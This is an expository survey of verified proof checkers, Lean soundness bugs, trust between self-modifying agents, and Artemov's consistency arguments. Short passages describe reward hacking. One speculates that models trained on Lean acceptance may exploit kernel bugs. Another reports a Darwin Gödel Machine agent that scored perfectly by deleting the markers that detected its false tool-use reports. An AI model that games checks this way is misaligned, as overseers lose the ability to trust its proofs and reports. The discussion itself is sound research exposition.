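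Let T be Milawa's theory and □H the statement that H has a primitive proof. When the new checker accepts H, T can prove □H. But by Löb's theorem, T cannot prove □H → H unless it already proves H. Milawa takes the step from □H to H outside the theory, by adding H to its list of theorems. This is safe if T proves □H only when □H is true, because then a primitive proof exists even though nobody has written it down. In 2014 Magnus Myreen and Davis proved Milawa sound, including this mechanism and the machine code that runs it. They used HOL4, which is related to HOL Light and has a stronger logic than Milawa's.

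Kumar and colleagues extended Harrison's work to HOL's rules of definition. In early versions of HOL, these rules allowed a contradiction. A user could define a constant c as "any two members of α are equal", where α can be any type. This makes c true if α has one member and false if α is bool. Since c itself does not mention α, it is the same constant in both cases, so it would be both true and false.

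This line of work reached a complete system with *Candle* (Abrahamsson, Myreen and colleagues, 2022). Candle is a copy of HOL Light that runs on CakeML, a version of the ML programming language with a verified compiler. Myreen (2021) describes CakeML programs with correctness proofs that extend to machine code, and in a few cases to the hardware. Candle's developers proved in HOL4 that every fact the machine code exports is valid in higher-order logic. Proving consistency still requires assuming that a large enough universe of sets exists, which HOL4 cannot prove.

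The MetaRocq project, formerly MetaCoq, verifies the proof assistant Rocq, formerly Coq, in Rocq itself. In Rocq, statements are types and proofs are programs. In *Coq Coq Correct!* (2020), Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues verified a type checker for most of the language, assuming normalisation, which means that evaluating a well-typed expression always ends in a normal form. The checker compares types by evaluating the expressions in them, so its termination depends on this assumption. Normalisation also implies that Rocq is consistent, because any proof of a falsehood would have a normal form, and inspecting the possible normal forms shows that none of them proves a falsehood. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Rocq therefore cannot prove the assumption if it is consistent.

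Mario Carneiro's Metamath Zero, from 2020, is a small checker for any theory whose axioms the user supplies. Carneiro aims to prove that if the checker's machine code accepts a file, then the theorems stated in the file follow from the axioms stated there. He does not aim to prove consistency. The claim could be true even if the axioms were inconsistent, so PA is strong enough for the proof. Carneiro specified the processor's instructions for this purpose but had not completed the proof by 2022.

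Lean is the proof assistant used in much recent AI mathematics. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents a second checker for Lean, written in Lean itself. It can check all of Lean's mathematical library and is 20 to 50% slower than the official C++ kernel. Lean can also be used to state and prove theorems about programs written in it, and the paper reports Carneiro's first steps toward verifying the new checker this way.

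| Checker | Verified in | Code implements the rules | Rules are consistent | Compiled program matches the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HOL Light (2006) | HOL Light | for a model without definitions | with axiom I, or without infinity | no |
| Milawa | Milawa, then HOL4 | yes | yes, in HOL4 | yes, in HOL4 |
| Candle | HOL4 | yes | assuming a large universe of sets | yes |
| MetaRocq | Rocq | for most of the language | assuming normalisation | in part |
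| Metamath Zero | Metamath Zero | intended | not claimed | intended |
| Lean4Lean | Lean | in part | not yet | no |

### Bugs in kernels

Sozeau and colleagues reported that users had found about one critical bug a year in Coq. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel* adds that Isabelle and many other proof assistants have had bugs that made a contradiction provable.

In 2015 Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu showed that Isabelle/HOL would accept a type and a constant defined in terms of each other, which allowed a simple diagonal argument. Let the type T contain the truth values true and c, and let c be the statement "T has two different members". If c is true, T contains only true, so c is false. If c is false, T contains both truth values, so c is true. The two definitions therefore make c a fixed point of negation. The code did what its designers intended, so a proof that it implemented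 the rules would not have revealed the problem. An attempt to prove the rules consistent would have failed at this point.

People found several bugs in Lean in 2026, some with the help of AI. Lean's release notes (2026) for 22 July report one that Patrick Hulin found using OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. The kernel did not reject stray variables in certain definitions. A malicious metaprogram (a Lean program that constructs definitions and proofs) could use this to make the kernel accept a proof of any statement. The metaprogram had to run in the same process as the kernel, where it would already have had cruder ways to do this.

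The next bug was more serious. On 25 July Ramana Kumar, one of Candle's developers, published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if we start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, we always reach 1. Lean accepted the proof, and so did nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's proof to a short proof of a contradiction, and Lean's developers had a fix within an hour.

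The bug concerned inductive types, which a user defines by listing the ways to build their members. In a nested inductive type, the new type appears inside an existing one, as when a tree consists of a label and a list of smaller trees. Lean's kernel replaces the inner part, "list of trees", with an auxiliary type. The existing type may take a parameter that none of its data uses. According to the developers, whom the forum user skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, such a parameter disappeared from the auxiliary type before the kernel had checked it, so an expression there that broke the typing rules could go undetected.

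Nanoda did check the parameter, but a version from a week earlier had an unrelated bug: it didn't verify the type name in an expression that picked out one component of a structure. Kumar's proof placed such an expression in the spot that Lean's kernel did not check. Kumar thought the timing of the two bugs was a coincidence, but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. This case weakens Harrison's first reply to the worry about circularity. A bug is unlikely to affect one particular proof by chance, but someone who wants a false proof can search for a bug and build the proof around it.

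Lean's notes for 28 July warn that the bug got past Comparator, the tool Lean's developers recommend for checking possibly dishonest proofs, and advise users who also run nanoda to update it. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-72844* (2026) reproduces the bug's entry in the public register of software vulnerabilities.

The developers' account describes the fault as an error in the implementation, not in Lean's theory. An attempt to prove that the kernel implements the theory's rules would therefore have exposed the missing check, and Gödel's theorem does not rule out such a proof. But Lean4Lean had the same bug, because Carneiro had copied its treatment of inductive types from the official kernel. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, lists inductive types among the remaining gaps in Lean4Lean's verification. It also criticizes Lean for having no complete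 specification of its theory apart from what the kernel accepts. A specification that only described the kernel's behaviour would have contained the bug, and only a proof of consistency could then have exposed it.

Other bugs lay outside the kernel, so even a perfect verification of the kernel would have missed them. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described one in a low-level function that extracts part of a string. Trail of Bits found it while using GPT-5.6 to review code. The bug affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1 and caused Lean to display a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as correct.

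*Who watches the watchers* (2026) reports a bug in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. If a program requests a read of 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the runtime adds space for its own records, and the total exceeds the largest number it can store and wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes but still tries to read the full amount. A crafted 156-byte ZIP file triggered the bug. Excluding such an error requires verifying that what the computer runs matches the code, as Candle's developers did.

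### Proofs that an AI writes

Users of these checkers increasingly get their proofs from AI. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for anyone to read. The next day the organisation that develops Lean reported that its checker had accepted the proof. The kernel examines every step, so the check doesn't depend on how the model found the proof or whether the model is reliable.

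The same arrangement works for software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) described a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The project started from existing fuzz tests, which run a library on many generated inputs to see whether it crashes but can never try every input. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, Claude turned the tests into mathematical specifications and wrote the proofs, which Rocq checked. When Claude found a bug, it corrected the library and proved the property for the new version. One bug, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than 2 gigabytes of memory.

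The proofs cover 239 entry points to the libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each is a proof that a test program will exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, on any input under 64 megabytes. The programs run on a single thread, and the proofs use a mathematical model of Linux and of RISC-V processors.

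Someone who relies on these proofs doesn't have to trust Claude's reasoning, or even the compiler, since the proofs are about the compiled machine code. They do have to trust Rocq's kernel and whatever runs it. They also have to trust that the hardware behaves as modeled, which it may not. In a Rowhammer attack, for example, a program repeatedly reads some memory cells to change bits in neighboring cells that it has no access to.

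The specification also has to be right, and that still depends on the model. If Claude misread a test when turning it into a specification, Rocq would correctly check a proof of the wrong statement. The Ethereum Foundation describes a similar risk in Lean's elaborator, which translates what the user writes into the kernel's language. A bug there cannot make a contradiction provable, but the kernel may check a valid proof of something the user did not mean.

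Such mistakes also happen without AI. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) reports three bugs in the verified part of libcrux, Cryspen's cryptographic library. Two were in the mathematical specification of ML-KEM, a method for exchanging secret keys, and the third was in a correctness proof that the documentation described as complete. Symbolic Software was in a public dispute with Cryspen at the time, but readers can confirm errors of this kind by checking the specification.

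The kernel has to be more robust when a capable model writes the proofs than when a person does. AI companies can train models by rewarding them for each proof that Lean accepts, and these models may learn to exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. Max and Thomas, who wrote the LessWrong essay, have bet $256 on whether such an exploit will fool people. Max wins if, within a year, a flawed AI-written proof passes Comparator, at least two experienced Lean programmers examine it, and nobody discovers the flaw for at least 48 hours.

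Thomas expects more bugs and more cheating but thinks the experts will notice. Comparator exports a suspicious proof as plain data, which cannot run code, and Lean programmers can examine it however they like. One of the simplest tests would have caught the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. Thomas's test writes the disproof's faulty type out as ordinary source code and gives it back to Lean, which reports an error before the type reaches the kernel.

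## Agents that must trust their own reasoning and their successors, 2003 to 2026

A program that rewrites its own code has to judge the new version with the reasoning it already has, whereas people who replace a proof checker can use any evidence they like, including proofs in a stronger theory. Schmidhuber designed such a program in *Gödel Machines* (2003). It accepts a rewrite only after proving that it is an improvement.

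### The Gödel machine

The machine starts with an ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher. Its axioms describe the hardware, the machine's own initial code, the designers' assumptions about the environment, and a utility function, such as the expected sum of future rewards. The axioms can include the code without circularity, just as a program can print its own source text. The searcher runs short programs that write proofs until one of them proves a "target theorem" of this form:

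utility of switching to the new program now > utility of keeping the current program and searching further.

The machine then hands control to the new program, which may replace anything, including the searcher. The right-hand side already accounts for every rewrite the current program might find later. Schmidhuber concludes that any rewrite the machine accepts is globally optimal, in the sense that it is better than waiting for another one.

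Schmidhuber's theorem assumes only that the axioms are consistent, which does not guarantee in general that what they prove is true. PA + not-Con(PA) is consistent if PA is, but it proves that a search for a contradiction in PA will eventually succeed. A machine with these axioms and no limit on its lifetime could prove that it should switch to a program that gets a reward only when the search succeeds. Consistency is enough when a finite calculation can settle the target theorem, because the axioms would then refute the theorem if it were false.

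Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove, and replies that if there is no proof, humans cannot do much either. He also suggests that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher may be an easy rewrite to justify. But a faster searcher is useful only if acting on the proofs it finds is useful, and to show that, the machine has to reason about proofs it has not found yet.

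### One valve and one successor

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff analysed this difficulty in 2013, in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. In a minimal version, an agent that reasons in a theory T is deciding whether to build a successor that also reasons in T. Let s be the sentence "opening the valve is safe". The successor will open the valve if it finds a proof of s in T, and otherwise it will do nothing. The agent will build the successor only if it can prove that the result will be safe:

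1. If the successor leaves the valve closed, nothing goes wrong. T proves this.
2. If the successor opens the valve, it has found a proof of s. T proves this from the successor's code, so T proves "if the successor opens the valve, then □s".
3. To conclude that opening the valve is safe, the agent needs □s → s.
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves □s → s only if T proves s.

So the agent can approve the successor only if T already proves that the valve is safe.

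If T does not prove s, the successor will never open the valve, and building it would be harmless. The agent cannot prove that building it is harmless, because T cannot rule out that T proves s and s is false.

The obstacle is more serious when the successor has many possible actions. An agent builds a faster successor to find proofs that the agent itself cannot foresee, so the agent needs □H → H for every sentence H that the successor might act on. The successor may also be the same agent at a later time, so an agent that demands a proof of safety cannot approve leaving itself in charge tomorrow unless it can already prove that every action it might take is safe.

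### Ways around the obstacle and their costs

One solution is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be PA, and let each Tₙ₊₁ extend Tₙ with the sentences "if Tₙ proves H, then H". An agent that reasons in T₅ can approve a successor that reasons in T₄, which can approve one that reasons in T₃, and so on. But each generation can prove less than the one before, and an agent that reasons in T₀ cannot approve another successor this way.

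Another solution, due to Benja Fallenstein, keeps the same theory in every generation but weakens the guarantee. The theory T_κ consists of PA, a new constant κ that stands for an unspecified natural number, and an axiom for each formula H:

if κ > 0 and T_κ proves H(κ), then H(κ − 1).

Suppose an agent takes an action only if T_κ proves that no harm will occur in the next κ steps, counting the action itself. The agent is considering a harmless step that hands control to a successor with the same rule. If κ = 0, there is nothing to prove. If κ > 0, the successor will act only if T_κ proves that κ harmless steps will follow. By the axiom, at least κ − 1 harmless steps really will follow, and the current step brings the total to at least κ. The agent can therefore approve a successor that uses the same theory, and that successor can approve its own in the same way.

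The theorems of T_κ are true whatever number κ stands for. When κ = 0, the new axioms hold trivially. If the theorems are true when κ = n, the axioms are true when κ = n + 1, and so are the theorems. Someone who reasons outside T_κ can therefore conclude that the agents will never cause harm. The agents cannot conclude this, because T_κ cannot prove that κ > 0, which leaves them unable to prove that their guarantee covers even one step. If T_κ did prove that κ > 0, it would prove □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, and by Löb's theorem it would be inconsistent.

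An agent could also require only that its successor act on proofs in T, not that the successor's actions be safe. The agent can prove that the successor meets this requirement by inspecting its code. Milawa does something similar when it accepts a sentence because a new checker has shown that a proof exists. But the agent then proves nothing about the consequences of its successor's actions, and it would reject a successor that used a better theory.

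### From two truth values to an interval

As Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) recount in *Understanding Trust*, Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. He did not show that such agents would approve their successors.

Lawvere's theorem suggests why probabilities might help. If B is the interval [0,1], negation sends p to 1 − p and leaves 1/2 unchanged. More generally, every continuous map g from [0,1] to itself has a fixed point, because g(x) − x is at least 0 at x = 0 and at most 0 at x = 1, so it equals 0 somewhere in [0,1]. So if all the permitted maps are continuous, the diagonal argument can't show that a table of maps to [0,1] is incomplete.

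The restriction to continuous maps matters because the discontinuous map that sends p to 1 when p is less than 1/2, and to 0 otherwise, has no fixed point. A system that assigns probabilities to statements about itself therefore cannot always compare those probabilities exactly with a threshold.

#### A probabilistic truth predicate

Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed in 2013 that a language can contain a symbol P for its own probabilities that is almost exact. Let prob(H) be the probability of the sentence H. Their reflection principle states that, for every sentence H and all rational numbers a and b,

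if a < prob(H) < b, then prob("a < P(⌜H⌝) < b") = 1.

The system is therefore certain of its own probabilities to any finite precision, but not of their exact values. The proof that such a system exists uses a generalisation of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

This avoids the liar paradox. Let L be equivalent to "P(⌜L⌝) < 1/2". If prob(L) were below 1/2, the system would assign probability 1 to "P(⌜L⌝) < 1/2", and hence to L, which is a contradiction. If prob(L) were above 1/2, the system would assign probability 1 to "P(⌜L⌝) > 1/2", and hence probability 0 to L, which is also a contradiction. So prob(L) is exactly 1/2. The principle does not require the system to assign probability 1 to the statement that P(⌜L⌝) has this exact value, and the system assigns probability 1/2 to "P(⌜L⌝) < 1/2".

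The construction has two limitations. No program can compute prob, because prob assigns 1 to every provable sentence and 0 to every refutable one, and no program can separate the two kinds. The system also assigns probability 0 to its own reflection principle. Let R be the principle written as a single sentence about P, and suppose the system assigns probability 1 to the statement that P obeys the laws of probability and assigns 1 to every theorem. For any rational c between 0 and 1, let L_c be equivalent to "P(⌜L_c⌝) < c". By the argument just given, prob(L_c) = c. If R and L_c were both true, P(⌜L_c⌝) would be below c, and by R it would also be 1. So R and L_c cannot both be true, and prob(R) is at most 1 − c. This holds for every such c, so prob(R) = 0.

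#### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Christiano introduced reflective oracles in 2015 as a foundation for game theory, in which each player must reason about others who are reasoning about that player. Sam Eisenstat connected these oracles to Lawvere's theorem in *Reflective oracles as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem* (2017).

The oracle answers questions of the form "does program i output 1 on input n with probability greater than p?", where the program may flip coins and consult the same oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability of output 1 is above p, and no if the probability of output 0 is above 1 − p. Otherwise it may answer at random, with any probabilities.

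Suppose a program queries an oracle on whether the program outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the probability were above 1/2, the oracle would return yes and the program would always output 0. If it were below 1/2, the oracle would return no and the program would always output 1. The probability must therefore be exactly 1/2, and the oracle returns yes or no with equal chance.

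Eisenstat used such an oracle to build a complete table. Some programs may never halt, so the construction first replaces each program with one that halts with probability 1. The new program asks the oracle whether the old one outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2. Half the time, it stops and outputs 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no". Otherwise it narrows the range of possible probabilities to the half the oracle indicated and repeats the procedure with that half's midpoint. If the old program outputs 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 with probability 0.3, the first answers are yes, no, yes and yes. The new program then outputs 1 with probability 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/16 + ... = 0.7.

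Let E(i, n) be the probability that the replacement for program i outputs 1 on input n. Every entry of this table has a value, and its rows include every function from the natural numbers to [0,1] that a program with access to the oracle can compute. Some row k is therefore the function 1 − E(n, n), so E(k, k) = 1 − E(k, k) and E(k, k) is 1/2. However, no program can compute a total table of all the total computable functions with values in {0, 1}.

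However, no program can compute a reflective oracle. A program that did could approximate the oracle's probabilities closely enough to give a definite answer about every program, and that answer would be right for every program that outputs 0 or 1. Another program could then look up the answer about itself and output the opposite, making that answer wrong. Eisenstat also shows how to derive Brouwer's theorem from the table, but notes that the derivation is circular, because the proof that reflective oracles exist relies on a generalisation of Brouwer's theorem.

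#### Logical inductors

*Logical Induction*, a 2016 paper by Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues, describes a program, called a logical inductor, that assigns probabilities to sentences each day and revises them as it finds proofs. A sentence's probability can be read as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the sentence is true. By definition, no polynomial-time trading strategy can make unlimited profits from a logical inductor's prices while risking only a limited loss. The traders' orders must depend continuously on the prices, so there is a fixed point at which they cannot profit, and the program finds prices close enough to it.

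Logical inductors have a form of self-trust. If today's inductor conditions on the event that it will assign H a probability above p on some later day, its probability for H is approximately p or more. This resembles □H → H, with "I will come to believe H" in place of "H is provable". The comparison with p has to be slightly blurred so that it depends continuously on the prices.

An inductor that reasons from PA also learns to expect that PA has no proof of a contradiction within a given length limit, and this limit can grow as fast as any computable function of the date. If PA neither proves nor refutes Con(PA), the probability the inductor assigns to Con(PA) approaches a value strictly between 0 and 1.

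These guarantees hold only in the limit, so they do not bound the inductor's error on any particular day, and the method is far too slow to use. The guarantees also concern beliefs, whereas an agent that builds a successor needs to know what the successor will do. Demski and colleagues sketch results for agents that maximise expected utility, including several that use updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses in advance how to respond to every possible observation. They aim to find conditions under which a property "tiles", meaning that agents with the property preserve it when they modify themselves.

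### Garrabrant's question

Eisenstat's table covers functions that a program can compute with an oracle. In *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory*, Garrabrant (2017) had asked whether a similar table exists for continuous functions, meaning a topological space X with a continuous map from X onto [0,1]^X, the space of all continuous functions from X to [0,1].

Each point of X stands for an agent that observes one other agent and then chooses between two actions. Its policy is a function from X to [0,1] that gives the probability of the first action for each agent it might observe. Garrabrant wants small changes in an agent to make only small changes in its policy, and wants every continuous policy to belong to some agent. However, no continuous policy always gives the best reply in the game of matching pennies, because a player's best reply changes abruptly when the opponent's probability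 of playing heads passes 1/2.

If such a space exists, Lawvere's theorem yields Brouwer's theorem for the interval. The usual diagonal argument can't rule out such a space, because every continuous map from [0,1] to itself has a fixed point. No such space exists for the circle, since a rotation can move every point. This gives Garrabrant a test for proposed constructions, because any that would also work for the circle must contain a mistake.

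Garrabrant first asked for something stronger, a continuous map from X to [0,1]^X with a continuous inverse. Eisenstat proved that this is impossible. If such a map existed, Lawvere's proof would give every continuous function g from [0,1] to itself a fixed point that varied continuously with g. This fails when g adds a small number t to x and cuts the result off at 0 and 1. The only fixed point is 1 when t is positive and 0 when t is negative, so it has to jump as t passes through 0.

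In the comments on Garrabrant's question, David Simmons ruled out the locally compact Polish spaces, a large class that includes the line and the plane. Simmons also proved that no metric space works if all the maps must be uniformly continuous, meaning that a given precision in the output requires only a fixed precision in the input. For any such table, one can construct a policy that needs more precise input than the table can use.

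McCallum claimed in 2020 to have proved that no space X has a continuous map onto [0,1]^X if [0,1]^X has a suitable topology. McCallum argues that because Lawvere's proof is constructive, such a map would have to contain enough information to find a fixed point of every continuous map from [0,1] to itself. McCallum then considers a restricted collection of real numbers in which Brouwer's theorem is supposed to fail for the interval.

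This last step does not work. Brouwer's theorem can fail in such a collection in two dimensions, but not in one. Given a continuous map g of the interval to itself, either some fraction is a fixed point or g(x) − x is nonzero at every fraction. In the second case, a program can compute a fixed point from g by repeatedly halving the interval and keeping the half where g(x) − x changes sign. Either way, the fixed point belongs to any collection of real numbers that contains everything computable from its members.

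McCallum's positive result uses two spaces, A′ and A″, whose points are the same sequences of zeros and ones of uncountable length. A basic open set of A″ fixes finitely many digits, while one of A′ can fix countably many. McCallum constructs a continuous map from A′ onto [0,1]^A″ and derives Brouwer's theorem from a generalised form of Lawvere's.

This derivation fails Garrabrant's test. McCallum proves the result for a class of spaces that includes the interval, and requires them to be contractible, meaning that they can shrink continuously to a point. But McCallum also says that the proof makes no essential use of this requirement. The circle meets all the other requirements, so the same proof would show that every rotation of the circle has a fixed point, which is false. The mistake probably concerns a condition that Higuchi singles out. The diagonal map, which sends x to E(x, x), is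 continuous on A′, but the proof also needs it to be continuous on A″. A continuous map from A′ onto [0,1]^A″ doesn't guarantee this, and McCallum asserts without a detailed argument that one can arrange it. It is therefore best to treat Garrabrant's question as open for the spaces that Simmons's results don't cover.

*The Countable Reals* (Bauer and Hanson, 2024) constructs a topos, a category in which one can do mathematics without the law of excluded middle. In this topos, the natural numbers map onto the set of all functions from the natural numbers to [0,1]. Lawvere's theorem then implies Brouwer's fixed-point theorem in every finite dimension inside the topos.

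The construction relies on a sequence of real numbers discovered by Joseph Miller, who proved that it exists using a generalisation of Brouwer's theorem. This derivation is therefore circular, like Eisenstat's. Cantor's method for finding a real number missing from a list works with approximations to the numbers on the list, and different approximations can lead to different missing numbers. Miller's sequence contains every number in [0,1] that a program can compute from the sequence, provided the result does not depend on which approximations the program uses. In the topos, this makes the sequence a complete list of the real numbers in [0,1]. The set of sequences of zeros and ones remains uncountable there, because swapping 0 and 1 still has no fixed point. As with reflective oracles, no program can compute Miller's sequence. If one could, it could fix one set of approximations and use Cantor's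 method to compute a missing number.

### Test scores in place of proofs

In practice, systems that rewrite their own code do not require proof that a change is an improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps an archive of coding agents built around a language model. It picks an agent from the archive, has it modify its own code, and tests the new version on programming tasks. Versions that still work join the archive and can produce further versions. On SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50%. Nobody had proved that these rewrites would be improvements, so Schmidhuber's remark that humans cannot do much without a proof was too pessimistic.

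*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes a general move from proofs to statistical estimates. The Huxley Gödel Machine estimates how well an agent's descendants will perform, not just the agent itself. The Red Queen Gödel Machine lets the evaluators evolve along with the agents. Zhang and colleagues point out that the Darwin Gödel Machine still depends on outside benchmarks and human-designed criteria.

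Löb's theorem does not affect these systems, because they accept a change based on its test score, without requiring a proof that the new agent's conclusions are true. But a test score is weaker evidence than a proof. An agent that fails one task in twenty has about an 8% chance of passing fifty independent tests in a row, and the tests may not resemble the tasks it meets later. Selection can also favour agents that exploit the test. In a Darwin Gödel Machine experiment meant to stop agents from falsely reporting that they had used a tool, one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect false reports.

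## Artemov's proof of consistency inside Peano arithmetic, 2019 to 2026

An agent that reasons in PA cannot prove Con(PA) if PA is consistent, let alone that everything PA proves is true. Sergei Artemov, a logician at the City University of New York, has argued since 2019 that PA can still prove its own consistency, because Con(PA) is a stronger statement than "PA is consistent". Unlike Willard, who weakened arithmetic so that he could add a consistency axiom, Artemov keeps PA and its standard provability predicate. He accepts the second incompleteness theorem and changes the form of the statement to be proved.

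### Consistency as a series of statements

In the 1920s David Hilbert set out to prove the consistency of mathematics by elementary reasoning about finite strings of symbols. Let C(n) be the sentence "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in PA". Artemov interprets Hilbert's notion of consistency as the series C(0), C(1), C(2) and so on, in which each sentence concerns one number. Con(PA) is the single sentence "for all x, C(x)". Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, concedes that Hilbert may never have stated this explicitly, and infers it from Hilbert's method of taking any given derivation and showing that it contains no contradiction.

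If PA is consistent, it proves each C(n) by calculation, so adding the whole series to PA as axioms gives no new theorems, whereas adding Con(PA) does. Artemov (2025) concludes in *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency* that the unprovability of Con(PA) does not make consistency unprovable.

Artemov explains the difference through nonstandard models, which satisfy all the axioms of PA but contain infinitely large elements besides the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Since PA does not prove Con(PA), some model has an element that satisfies the formula "x codes a proof of 0 = 1". PA refutes this formula for every ordinary number, so the element must be infinitely large and does not code an actual derivation. PA has no formula that picks out exactly the ordinary numbers, so "for all x" in Con(PA) also covers the infinitely large elements.

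The philosopher Riki Heck rejected this explanation on the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list, arguing in *Forward* (2019) that nonstandard models help determine what PA can prove, but not what Con(PA) means. As usually interpreted, Con(PA) is about the ordinary numbers and is true exactly when PA is consistent. The Paris–Harrington theorem, a true statement of combinatorics that PA cannot prove, also fails in some nonstandard models, and Heck sees no difference between the two that would let Artemov accept the theorem's usual formalization but reject Con(PA). Heck seems right about what Con(PA) means, but a proof of the series might still count as a proof of consistency, depending on what it takes to prove infinitely many sentences at once.

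### Selector proofs

A selector proof in T of a series of sentences F₀, F₁, F₂ and so on has two parts:

- The selector is a computable function s. Artemov requires it to be primitive recursive.
- The verifier is a proof in T that, for every x, s(x) codes a proof in T of the sentence Fₓ.

Artemov points out that mathematicians already prove things this way. The principle of complete induction is that if a formula holds of a number whenever it holds of all smaller ones, then it holds of every number. In PA this principle is an infinite series of sentences, one for each formula φ. The textbook proof of each sentence applies ordinary induction to "φ holds of every number smaller than x", and PA can verify that this method always works. Artemov argues that anyone who rejects selector proofs must also deny that PA proves complete induction. However, the two cases differ because PA has a single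 sentence for consistency, Con(PA), but none that expresses complete induction for all formulas.

The selector s must be an explicit function because a theory can prove that a proof exists when none does. If PA is consistent, for example, PA + not-Con(PA) falsely proves that 0 = 1 has a proof in PA. A selector has to give a specific proof for each n, and T can compute s(n) for any given n and check it. So if T is consistent, s(n) codes a proof of Fₙ. If T is inconsistent, it proves every formula, including Fₙ. Selector proofs therefore add no new theorems to T.

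The simplest selector proof of consistency concerns a theory stronger than PA. Let PA₀ be PA, let each PAₙ₊₁ be PAₙ with the extra axiom Con(PAₙ), and let PA^ω contain the axioms of all these theories. Any derivation in PA^ω uses finitely many axioms, so it is a derivation in some PAₙ. Since Con(PAₙ) is an axiom of PA^ω, PA^ω proves that this derivation does not end in 0 = 1. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi asked Artemov in 2021 what was wrong with this argument. Artemov answered that it is a valid selector proof, even though PA^ω cannot prove Con(PA^ω). The proof's weakness is that anyone who doubts that PA^ω is consistent has no reason to accept the axioms Con(PAₙ).

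### The proof for PA

PA has no such axioms, so Artemov uses PA's restricted truth predicates. Given a derivation D in PA, with code d, the selector constructs a proof of C(d) as follows:

1. Join all the formulas in D, with their free variables universally quantified, into one sentence K.
2. Choose a restricted truth predicate Tr that covers sentences as complex as K. PA proves "if K, then Tr(⌜K⌝)".
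3. PA proves K, because every line of D is a theorem of PA. So PA proves Tr(⌜K⌝).
4. PA also proves that Tr does not hold of 0 = 1.
5. PA concludes that 0 = 1 is not one of the formulas in D, which gives C(d).

More complex derivations need more complex truth predicates, and by Tarski's theorem no single predicate works for all of them. But PA can verify that the recipe succeeds for every derivation, so it proves "for every x, s(x) codes a proof of C(x)".

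Much of this is older than Artemov's work. His selector comes from Andrzej Mostowski's 1952 proof that PA proves the consistency of every finite set of its own axioms. In a message to the same mailing list, the mathematician Timothy Chow said he thought results of this kind had been known for a long time (Chow 2019, *Forward*).

### From "every instance is provable" to "every instance holds"

PA proves that every C(x) has a proof, but it cannot prove that every C(x) is true. That would require PA to prove "if C(x) is provable, then C(x)" for all x at once, and PA would then prove Con(PA). For a particular n, computing s(n) gives the code of a specific proof of C(n), which can be used in PA, but there is no specific proof to use when x is unspecified.

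The theory PA + not-Con(PA) proves one of the two statements and refutes the other. Artemov observes that the construction works for every theory that extends PA, so it works for this one. The theory therefore proves that, for every x, it has a proof that x does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in the theory. It also proves that some x does code such a proof. The two theorems are compatible because the theory also proves that it proves every sentence.

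Elijah Gadsby found a condition under which the general step is possible. Suppose PA can prove that all the proofs s(x) use axioms from one finite set. For any such set and any formula F, PA proves that if F(x) follows from the set, then F(x) holds. PA can therefore conclude "for all x, F(x)". In *Non-Compact Proofs*, Artemov (2025) calls selector proofs of this kind compact. The logician Lev Beklemishev had asked which consistency proofs the second theorem rules out, and Artemov answers that it rules out the compact ones.

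Artemov compares a non-compact proof with a hypothetical method that, for any n, produces a pair of twin primes above n and a proof that the pair meets these conditions. If PA could verify that the method always works, mathematicians would agree that there are infinitely many twin primes. But they would be assuming that what PA proves is true, which someone asking whether PA is consistent cannot assume.

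### The cheap selector

There is a much easier selector for the same series. Given x, check whether x codes a proof of 0 = 1.

- If it does not, turn the record of the check into a proof of C(x).
- If it does, extend that proof by deriving C(x) from 0 = 1.

Either way, the result is a proof of C(x), as PA can easily verify. The selector works for every theory with enough arithmetic, including inconsistent ones. With help from Albert Visser, Heck used the same division into cases to show that a fragment of PA proves "for every n, T proves that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in T" even when T is PA with 0 = 1 as an extra axiom. Heck compared this notion of consistency with Rosser's.

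In *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, Artemov (2019) replied that Heck had misunderstood the proposal and was criticising a statement that Artemov had already rejected in the original paper. Heck answered that the proof Artemov endorsed is just an informal proof of the same statement.

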